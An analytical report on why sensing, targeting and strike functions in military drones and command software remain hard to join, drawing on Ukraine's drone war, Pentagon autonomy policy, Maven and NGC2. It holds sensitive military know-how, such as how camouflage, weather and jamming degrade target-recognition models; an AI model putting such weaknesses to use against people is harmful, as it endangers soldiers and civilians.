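# Technical limits on joining sensing, decision and action in autonomous military systems, and the fragility of human-machine networks

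## What autonomy means in a military system, and the claim to be tested

An autonomous military system is a machine or software that carries out part of a military task without a person directing each step. That part can be small, such as keeping a drone level in a gust of wind, or nearly the whole task, such as searching an area for vehicles and attacking those that match a description. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most of those drones still depend on a person at the other end of a communication link.

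Public debate about autonomous weapons is mainly about whether it is legal or moral to let a machine decide to kill. A more practical claim is that military missions need human input to succeed, because engineers cannot yet combine the machines into a system that works without people. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "autonomy", "human input" and "need" mean, and people on both sides use these terms loosely.

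### From sensing to striking

Engineers describe an autonomous machine as running a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors turn the surroundings into data, such as camera frames or radar returns. Software, or a person, uses the data to work out what is there and what to do about it. Motors, control surfaces or a weapon then carry out the decision. The action changes the situation, the sensors pick up the change, and the cycle starts again. A drone holding its height repeats the cycle many times a second, while a headquarters may take hours to complete it once.

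Military planners divide a strike into a longer sequence, the kill chain. The common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a unit wants to stop a supply truck on a road behind the front. A reconnaissance drone sends back video, and an analyst notices a vehicle under some trees (find). The unit works out its coordinates (fix). The truck drives on, so someone has to keep it in view (track). A commander judges whether it is worth attacking and picks an available weapon, such as a small explosive drone (target). A pilot flies the drone into the truck (engage). The unit then uses the reconnaissance drone to check whether the truck has stopped (assess).

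Each of these steps involves sensing, deciding and acting, and each passes something to the next. Planners call the sequence a chain because an interruption at any step can stop the whole process. If the truck moves behind a warehouse between the tracking and the strike, good coordinates and a working drone will not help.

The truck example also involves several people. CSIS counts three to six for a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its own camera: the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an opponent's radio, navigation and sensor signals. These people, together with their software, sensors, weapons and radio links, form a human-machine network.

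### Autonomous in which function?

An automated machine follows a fixed rule when a known input arrives. An autonomous one receives a goal and works out the steps itself, in surroundings that its designers could not list in advance. The difference is one of degree, and it does not depend on whether the machine uses artificial intelligence. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), which covers the Pentagon's latest revision of its policy, quotes a defence official who expected some autonomous weapons to have no AI. For example, a defensive gun can select and shoot targets by following one simple rule, which is to fire at anything approaching above a set speed.

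So calling a system "autonomous" is of little use without naming the function it performs by itself. A drone may navigate by itself when satellite signals fail. It may carry automatic target recognition, software that detects, classifies and tracks possible targets in sensor data. It may also have last-mile guidance, which steers it through the final approach after a person has confirmed the target. Ukrainian units use such functions as separate modules. A drone with all three can still need a person to decide where to look and whether a target is worth hitting.

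End-to-end autonomy is a much stronger property. It requires one system to carry out the whole chain from search to strike, with no human input after launch. CSIS holds that nobody has fielded it in an individual drone, "despite the marketing noise", and that Russia has come closest with the V2U drone. In the same paper, CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements are consistent only if a weapon can strike without an operator and still not do the whole job, which for CSIS includes planning the route and choosing how to attack.

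The functions described so far belong to the platform, a single vehicle or weapon. The orchestration layer is software above the platforms that merges sensor data, assigns tasks and coordinates many platforms at once. For the truck, it might combine the reconnaissance video with a report from an acoustic sensor, assign the nearest armed drone even though it belongs to a neighbouring unit, and keep other aircraft out of that drone's way. Progress in one layer does not bring progress in the other. An army can have highly autonomous drones that share no data, or excellent software directing hundreds of drones that each need a pilot. The software is a decision-support system as long as a person approves every recommendation. Without that approval, the software selects the targets and the drone only carries out the strike.

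### The American definition and its overdue revision

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted, but the one most people argue over comes from the US Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The department revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator.

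This functional definition depends on what the person does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Classifying a weapon therefore depends heavily on what "select" means. If the commander picks a particular truck and the drone flies the last kilometre alone, a person has selected the target and the weapon is only semi-autonomous. But the semi-autonomous category also covers "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it is unclear whether "the trucks on this road" are such a group. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July that no one can agree on what the term means.

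The directive sorts weapons by the position of the human relative to the loop, the loop being the cycle that ends in an engagement:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each engagement.
- **On the loop:** the system can engage by itself, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the person has no part in the engagement after launch.

These positions place different demands on the communication link. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person chose its target, even though it may need no link after launch. A person on the loop needs a working link for as long as the weapon might fire, and must receive the picture early enough to act on it. This middle position can therefore depend on the link for longer than either of the others.

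The directive does not forbid weapons of the third kind, though Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it does. The policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. A panel of senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Nobody has defined "appropriate" precisely.

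On 5 June 2026 President Trump reopened the policy by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's other title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. The memorandum contains little about what the update should change, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify who or what must do the monitoring. If it has to be a remote person, a drone that loses its link is uncontrollable until the link returns, whereas if onboard software may do it, the requirement can be met without any person.

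A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops, allies and partners, which is an argument about whether the weapons work. He asked what would offset the dangers if the new text shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan Jingjing, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua dispatch relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text was still the latest public one, and nobody outside the government could tell what the revision changed or whether the Pentagon had finished it.

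CSIS wants the revision to change the definition itself. It argues that the test is functional, so software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike should count because it performs the function. The proposed wording covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The current directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so the worry about a gap is fair. Command software could make the lethal choice without being subject to the tests that apply to the drone.

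The proposal covers software that, by CSIS's account, does not yet work without an operator but will "soon". Its scope is also inconsistent. One sentence after the definition, the paper extends the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include a program that only sorts video for a human analyst. The narrower definition is better because it would require testers to examine the connections between platforms as well as the platforms themselves, and the claim about human input is largely about those connections.

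### The argument in numbered steps

1. Engineers build the functions of military systems separately, and armed forces buy them separately.
2. Parts that work alone can fail once someone joins them, in ways that tests of the single parts do not reveal.
3. The links between people and machines often break in combat.
4. People now fill the gaps, by noticing errors, carrying information across and improvising when something stops working.
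5. Therefore missions need human input in order to succeed.

The first four are matters of fact. The Pentagon has long accepted something close to two of them. The 2012 directive's list of causes of failure, quoted in a notice by the Federation of American Scientists, includes "human-machine interaction failures" and "communications degradation" alongside coding errors and cyber attacks. The 2023 version partly supports the fourth. Under it, a weapon that cannot keep its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must either break off or get more input from an operator, and if the link is down it can only break off.

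Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that nothing else can fill the gaps as well as people do. Better software might, and so might using more drones. For example, a commander who expects two drones in three to lose track of the truck can send five and accept the waste.

The third premise raises a different problem, because opponents of the claim start from it too. CSIS describes the link to a human operator as the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most platforms then crash or drift off course. On this view, the link's fragility is the best reason to stop relying on the operator. A defender of the claim has to show that what people contribute outweighs the disadvantages of depending on the link, or that they can contribute when no link is needed.

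Some human input needs no communications link. A commander can set the search area, time limit and kind of target before launch, and nobody can jam those instructions afterwards. If that input is enough to satisfy the claim, the claim is close to trivial, because somebody always decides to launch, and even a strong supporter of independent weapons could accept it. The version worth testing concerns human input after launch, or at least between steps of the kill chain.

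### What sort of necessity, and for how long

Something is operationally necessary if a mission cannot succeed without it, whether or not law or ethics also requires it. Operational, legal and ethical requirements can differ. A weapon might sink ships reliably without human supervision and still be unlawful. The law might require a human approval that delays a strike until the target has gone. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill will still object even if the machine hits the right target more often.

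The legal requirement is unsettled. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons at talks in Geneva in September. The text is not binding, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* noted that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. The final report still treats human control and judgement as conditions for complying with international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). More specific duties were dropped. According to the account Tan Jingjing relays, American and Russian diplomats pressed on the last day to remove several, including human review of AI-identified targets before a strike and a requirement that the systems behave "predictably" and "reliably".

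By contrast, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of 10 June would require that operators can supervise these weapons, intervene and take manual control. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill's passage through Congress was then uncertain.

A commander would want predictability and reliability even without a treaty, so legal and operational requirements overlap. How far they overlap depends on what counts as success. Hitting a friendly vehicle or an empty field is a failure by any military standard. Whether a strike that destroys its target but also kills bystanders has failed depends on what the commander set out to do. If success were defined to include meeting every legal duty, all those duties would become operational requirements, and the claim would be true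 by definition. A fairer test starts with failures that any commander would recognise.

The fourth premise is that missions need people now, and showing that they always will would require finding a limit that better engineering does not remove. A drone strike takes three to six people in 2026, which shows how crews manage with the equipment they have. CSIS draws the opposite lesson from the same headcount: "Software is the only way out." An opponent who changes tactics after every test might be a lasting limit, though such an opponent troubles human crews too. The need for people could also end at different times for different missions, sooner for a warship alone on open water than for a truck on a road shared with civilians.

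## Autonomy built one function at a time

Ukraine is a good place to check the first premise, that engineers build the functions of military systems separately and armed forces buy them separately, because its army buys drones by the million and its firms talk fairly openly about what they put inside them. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once worked in the Ukrainian defence ministry, described the state of the technology in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees knew the equipment well, but some were also selling it, and many of the product figures come from the manufacturers, so their admissions of failure are probably more reliable than their performance claims.

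Bondar concluded that AI has improved several functions but that they "have not converged into a seamlessly integrated autonomous process". She told the journalist Scott Nover that autonomy at the front was "very partial". The functions she examined were automatic target recognition, navigation (including last-mile guidance), and the analysis of reconnaissance data, and each stops working for different reasons.

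### Analysing reconnaissance data

Ukrainian sources feed tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text into Delta, the army's command software, every day. Analysts cannot look at all of it, so software screens it first and flags what deserves attention. For video, a neural network detects objects in each frame, labels them and follows them from one frame to the next. At 30 or more frames a second, with millions of pixels in each, this takes a lot of computing power, so the defence ministry rations it. Its software prioritises feeds showing fighting or moving vehicles over feeds of empty fields, and the ministry saves the heavier analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage that people find hard to read. In early 2025 human operators still classified and logged most events.

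The ministry's Avengers team learned early how quickly such software can become obsolete. In 2022, when Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine, the team trained models to recognise the vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along the main roads. The models lost much of their value when the Russians withdrew from the north and their equipment stopped moving freely along highways. Drone footage had different angles, resolutions and object sizes, so the team had to write labelling rules, build new datasets and train again. The models had become less useful without any attack or bug, because the conditions in use differed from those in their training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

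The team also found that several small models, each trained on footage from a particular type of drone or satellite, were more accurate than a single large one, so even recognising vehicles from above worked better as several functions than as one.

Tools that process sound and text follow much the same pattern. Zvook, a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres, detects low-flying drones at up to 4.8 kilometres and raises false alarms in 1.6 percent of cases. When a new type of drone appears, the engineers need about a week to record enough of its sound and can then update every station remotely. Griselda is a program that transcribes intercepted Russian calls and sifts chat messages. Its founder estimates that it cuts human labour by 99 percent, but that estimate covers only the processing. After the program places a reported vehicle on a map, an operator flies a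 drone to the location to check whether the vehicle is there.

In practice, a person connects the functions. The analysis produces a labelled point on a map, and the person passes it to the next stage of the kill chain.

### Recognising a target

Automatic target recognition does a similar job on board the drone. Bondar reports that its usable range in combat rose from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The extra distance helps because jammers around important equipment tend to cut the radio link over the last few hundred metres.

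Ordinary and infrared cameras work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Radar and microphones can help, but they have their own limits. Dense urban areas confuse both the software and trained operators. Both armies also set up inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions, and hide the real ones.

Bondar's study is not quite consistent about decoys. Its summary says AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but its chapter on target recognition lists the same tricks among the main obstacles for algorithms and people. Both can be true at different times, since a model newly trained on the latest decoys may recognise them well until the opponent makes new ones. This is why Ukrainian engineers retrain their models so often.

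To retrain a model, people must collect and label pictures of the new decoy or camouflage, run the training and install the update on the drones. Military vision systems typically need labelled data for each type of vehicle and each environment, according to *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), a study of how well image models classify partly hidden vehicles. A drone that is destroyed when it hits its target can carry only a cheap computer, so Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets. These models are quick to retrain, but their datasets omit many combinations of vehicle, season and background.

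The labels are also coarse. ZIR, a kit that adds target recognition to strike drones, can identify infantry, trucks, armoured vehicles and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Correctly labelling a vehicle as a minivan does not show whether soldiers are using it.

SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by an American technology policy group, recounts that automatic target recognition was already sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain in the 1980s and 1990s. Machine learning has since replaced most of the older methods, which raises the question of how much of that sensitivity remains.

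### Accuracy when the conditions change

Manufacturers' figures are of little help here. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law says its module for spotting Shahed attack drones is around 80 percent accurate and has a range of 50 to 1,000 metres "depending on weather conditions". A single accuracy figure is hard to use when the range can vary by a factor of twenty. Research laboratories have published more informative tests.

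In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had a general-purpose image model sort 289 images of vehicles into broad types such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. The images came from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The model was right 81 percent of the time on the first video, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third. The researchers attributed the difference to video quality.

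The model did only the easier half of the job, because people had already found the vehicles and cropped the pictures around them. However, it had received no special training for the task, and a purpose-built model might well do better. The sample is also small. The variation between videos seems most relevant, because a commander who knew only the average over the three could not tell whether the software was about to perform as it did on the first or the second.

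In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, another TNO team (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured how camouflage affects object detection. They trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor at once. Performance dropped substantially. The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart once branches or nets covered the details.

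The team then used image-editing AI to paint artificial camouflage onto the training pictures and trained the detector again. Its mean average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how often it is right. The gain for multi-spectral camouflage was only 4.4 points, even after the team had tuned the image editor on real examples. This is fairly good news for the builders of such systems, because the detector improved without any real camouflaged vehicles in its training pictures. But the team knew in advance which kinds of camouflage to paint, and an army facing a new design would not.

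*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested a detector that looks for drones in camera images, using artificial scenes that were identical except for the weather. Snow lowered its mean average precision by 8.1 points and fog by 6.2. The share of drones it missed rose much more, by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while false alarms hardly changed. Rain reduced performance moderately, and falling leaves had almost no effect.

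Operators can correct false alarms more easily than missed targets. If the software marks a haystack as a tank, an operator can look at the picture and reject it. If the software misses a drone, an operator who reviews only what it has flagged has nothing to check. Catching the miss would require watching all the raw video, which is the job the software was supposed to take over.

An opponent who looks for weaknesses in a detector can degrade its performance more than weather can. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), deliberate changes to vehicles' appearance cut one detector's score from 99.5 to 38.2 percent.

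A good score can also overstate what a model can do. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class so that it could test models trained on civilian pictures. This is a sensible way to find out whether cheap civilian data can help an army, but a model could get every answer right without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

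All these tests compare software with software, mostly in easier and harder conditions, so they don't show whether a person would do better. Press reports in 2024 gave a comparison between software and people for the Pentagon's Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the project covers target recognition as well as the command software of that name. The recognition software identified about 60 percent of objects, and army analysts identified 84 percent. Image models have changed so much since then that the gap is now mainly of historical interest, but a current comparison would be very useful for judging the claim about human input.

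### Navigation and the last kilometre

A drone that loses satellite signals can find its position by comparing its camera picture with stored satellite images and terrain data. It can also estimate its own movement from the way features on the ground shift between frames. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Russian developers are now using AI for the same purpose in drones and cruise missiles.

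Navigation has probably matured earlier than target recognition because roads and rivers are not deliberately hidden, as targets often are, but it still has limits. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first rely on visual navigation only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked out too few features higher up. Better algorithms and a lot of flight data raised the ceiling to 300 metres. Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which people plan in advance. One operator of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told Bondar that he received a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The Lyutyi could fly parts of the route by itself, but in early 2025 an operator still flew most final approaches by hand.

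On small drones the division of labour is usually reversed. A pilot flies to the area, finds the target on the video and selects it. One algorithm then follows the target in the picture while another steers the drone towards it, and both keep working if the radio link fails. This last-mile guidance is a narrow function that does not identify the target, so if the pilot selects an inflatable decoy, the drone will attack it. Operators told Bondar that the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", which means it will probably hit a tank but can easily miss the weak point in the armour.

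Which function is hardest depends on the mission. For drones that intercept other drones, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, considers steering harder than detection and tracking, because the target moves fast in three dimensions, the air is thinner at altitude and the Shahed leaves turbulence behind it. Progress with trucks on the ground therefore transfers only partly to targets in the air.

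### Why firms sell modules

Ukrainian firms package these functions as modules. A typical module is smaller than a bar of soap and consists of a chip with software on it, sometimes with a camera.

The first is cost. Bondar gives a price of about $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's guidance module, and the company says the upgrade adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. An army that expects to lose most of its drones cannot put expensive computers in them. A module also separates the software from the airframe, so a firm that retrains its recognition model can replace only that part. And a small company can concentrate on a single problem. Even so, the module, TFL-1, took nearly two years of engineering, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

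One module can also serve many platforms. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reported that TFL-1 was going into the Vyriy-10, and that a company claimed it made strikes two to four times as effective. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Ukrainian authorities had approved the same module on the UB60D, a drone from another manufacturer. The Kolibri 10 Advance, built by a third company, followed in July. The army encourages this by registering modules as supply items separate from the drones. Both parts of the first premise are therefore true for Ukraine.

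Fitting one module to one airframe is the simplest kind of integration, but it is still difficult. The makers of ZIR have ready-made settings for common quadcopters, but every new drone design needs manual adjustments. The whole process takes from several weeks to a month, which is a long time in a war where tactics change within weeks. For fixed-wing aircraft, the company supplies the wiring and essential components, and the aircraft's builder has to work out the balance and where to put the camera. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that TFL-1 could not be fitted to fixed-wing drones at all because its developers had designed it around quadcopters.

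The numbers were also small at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of a total of nearly 2 million. Bondar sometimes describes that total as drones built and sometimes as drones contracted. At a CSIS event, published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), she gave one reason for the small share. She said AI is mainly used on these drones to get past jamming, but "AI is really hard", and a fibre-optic cable between drone and pilot solves the same problem more simply.

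Production has since grown a lot. Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month, according to DroneXL (2026). On 3 December 2026 the firm merged with Odd Systems, a maker of drone cameras. Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* reports that the two companies' products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers. Because that count includes the cameras, it doesn't show how many drones have autonomous functions.

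### The Fourth Law's road map

The Fourth Law has published a five-stage plan for full autonomy, and Bondar considers it typical of the Ukrainian approach. By late 2026 the company had reached the first two stages and part of the third:

1. Terminal guidance, another name for last-mile guidance. This is TFL-1, now in mass production. On the Kolibri an operator can select a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone finishes the attack even if it loses contact.
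2. Guidance for bombing. The drone drops a munition instead of crashing into the target. The company launched this module, TFL-2, in 2025. An operator selects the target, the software works out when to release the bomb and flies the drone clear, and the operator takes it home.
3. Target detection and engagement. The company sells a module that outlines Shahed drones in a thermal image. A human pilot still decides when and from where to attack, and the company has said it is working on automating that decision.
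4. Navigation without satellite signals. The company describes this as a longer-term aim. TFL-1 has a simpler cruise mode, which keeps a jammed drone on its course until the link returns.
5. Automatic take-off and landing, also a longer-term aim.

A drone would take off, navigate, search, attack and perhaps land, which is not the order in which the plan numbers these functions. Each function is a separate engineering problem, and the company could solve the fifth before the third. Bondar writes that the company hopes a pilot will one day only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. That would require most of the functions to work together on one flight, but the plan has no stage for integrating them.

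Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) calls the third stage "target detection and engagement", while Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls it "autonomous search and destroy". These terms describe different tasks. Detection works on whatever the camera is pointing at, while a search also requires deciding where to look, how long to stay and when to give up. The pilot currently makes those decisions.

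The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years, and that certain standardised missions might become autonomous within five to ten. This modest forecast deserves some weight because a firm that sells autonomy has reasons to be optimistic about the technology.

### A stage or a lasting limit?

Some of the integration that Bondar found missing has since taken place or come to light. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), drones found and struck targets without an operator choosing them in a test near Bakhmut two years ago and in a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones that can pick out a target, lock onto it and attack with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток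 уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів*, 2026). The gap between recognition and guidance is therefore not permanent. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September summary of the whole field, was more cautious and concluded that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

The Ukrainian government treats fragmentation as a temporary stage. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, first wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate goal, according to The Cipher Brief. Part of the fragmentation may come from organisation rather than technology. Mamediieva (2025), in *Military AI*, argued that Ukraine's projects mostly respond to immediate needs at the front and that the country lacks a long-term strategy for integrating AI into its forces. According to Bondar's later account, as summarised in Small Wars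 Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Russia has connected state policy, civilian developers and lessons from combat more deliberately. If separate budgets and small companies are the cause, money and planning could remove much of the fragmentation.

I would separate two things here.

The modular design will probably last because it is cheap and convenient. It also does not prevent anyone from building a joined system, since one small computer can run both recognition and guidance and pass the target from one to the other. The weakness of recognition under new conditions is a harder problem. Joining the functions does not solve it, and a drone that selects its own targets depends more on recognition than one whose pilot has already looked at the picture.

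How long this weakness lasts depends on how quickly engineers can update the models as the battlefield changes. Zvook's engineers need a week to train their model on a new sound, while soldiers can cover a truck with branches in an afternoon. Artificial training data like that of Stein and colleagues could shorten the delay, at least for changes that somebody anticipated.

People retrain the models between missions, so the need for retraining does not directly support the claim that missions need human input after launch. An army could end up with many engineers and very few pilots if its models stay accurate from one update to the next. When conditions change faster than the models are updated, someone or something has to notice during the flight that the software is no longer reliable.

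## Command software that does not join up

A drone whose recognition software has become unreliable can still be useful if another sensor is watching the same road and an orchestration layer compares the two reports. Ukraine's army already relies on such a layer. The Pentagon has several and has spent much of 2026 trying to merge them.

### What the software has to do

Command software has to merge the sensor reports on the supply truck and assign a drone to it. It also has to show everyone the same map, so that the drone crew and the artillery battery work from the same positions. It must keep aircraft clear of shells and each other, and mark friendly vehicles so that nobody attacks them. After the strike, it records the result so that another crew does not waste a drone on the wreck.

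A small unit can do all this with radios and a paper map, but Ukraine as a whole cannot, because it fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS thinks the arrangement would be "ungovernable" without a common layer.

### How two working systems disagree

Suppose the drone crew and the battery use different systems, and each works well by itself. Problems can start with the data format. If the crew's system sends the vehicle type as a word and the battery's system accepts only a number, the message may fail and the truck may never appear on the battery's map. It is worse if the message gets through but is misread. If one program sends speed in kilometres per hour and the other reads the figure as metres per second, a truck doing 50 kilometres per hour appears to be doing 180.

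Time stamps cause less obvious errors. The crew's system may record when the camera saw the truck, while the battery's system records when the message arrived. If the message takes 30 seconds to arrive, a truck moving at 50 kilometres per hour will be more than 400 metres from where the battery's map shows it.

Two systems can place the same coordinates at different points. Soviet-era military maps and satellite navigation use different models of the Earth's shape, so in Ukraine the same latitude and longitude can mean two points roughly 100 metres apart. Heights can also differ by tens of metres when one system measures from sea level and another from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. This difference matters a lot when software keeps drones apart by stacking them at different altitudes.

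These errors also make it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same vehicle. If the battery's own sensor also reports the truck, 400 metres from the position in the delayed report, the software has to treat the reports as one truck or two. If it wrongly records two trucks, the unit may send two drones. If it wrongly merges two vehicles and one of them is friendly, the friendly label can disappear or end up on the enemy truck.

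Permissions can hide the problem altogether. If the truck's position comes from a source that the battery's soldiers are not cleared to see, their system withholds it and their screen shows an empty road, as it would if no truck were there.

A soldier can repair most of this with one radio call, if there is time and somebody suspects an error. Engineers can prevent much of it by agreeing on units, clocks, map references, numbering and access rules. Each agreement is fairly easy, but many are needed. Connecting 40 applications directly to one another takes 780 translators, one for each pair, while a common standard reduces that to 40, one for each application.

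### From CJADC2 to Maven

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and for sharing their data with allies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in April 2025. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* found that the concept still lacked a framework to guide investment and measure progress, and recommended creating one. GAO also identified several problems between organisations that "no one is currently addressing".

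Meanwhile, each service was building its own version. The Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force the Advanced Battle Management System, the Marine Corps Project Dynamis, and the Army Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2).

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, tried to centre the effort on one system. He ordered that Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. His memo made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

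Maven began in 2017 with target recognition. The current software also merges feeds onto a shared map, follows targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In a public demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, clicked on an object to log it as a detection, moved it into a workflow and chose a way to attack it. Decision-makers had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

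Maven is popular with the armed forces. By March every regional command was using it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

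But Maven does only part of the orchestration layer's work. CSIS points out that Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting, so it does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of unmanned platforms in real time. A former senior defence official similarly told DefenseScoop that sharing a picture and commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official thought Maven's new status could in theory lead the military to carry out targeting through it, whereas so far it has produced targets and passed them to people for review.

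Stanley said in September that the department was very good at tactical uses, but not at "understanding the entire data architecture" or at connecting operations to the supply chains behind them.

### The Army's version and the vendors' versions

The Army has a Maven contract and is also building NGC2. For about a year it tested two NGC2 prototypes. Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, supplied the 4th Infantry Division with everything from data transport to applications. Lockheed Martin built a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division. The Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* presented this arrangement as useful competition.

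In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, using its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry (Breaking Defense, 2026). The ten-year contract is worth up to $20 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Lockheed would now help implement Anduril's product.

Drone makers have created another kind of fragmentation by selling their own control software, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. According to CSIS, each product coordinates only its maker's drones. The Army has now made Lattice its common layer. This may work well, because NGC2 already carries more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, but it also gives Anduril control of the layer that its competitors' products have to connect to.

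The 4th Infantry Division used the system in July for a simulated battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Soldiers found the live location tracking useful, but some temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version had required soldiers to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready but not done".

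Auditors and legislators have been more hesitant. In December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). In August 2026, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) concluded that the Army needed better schedule and cost information before extending its new battlefield networks to more units.

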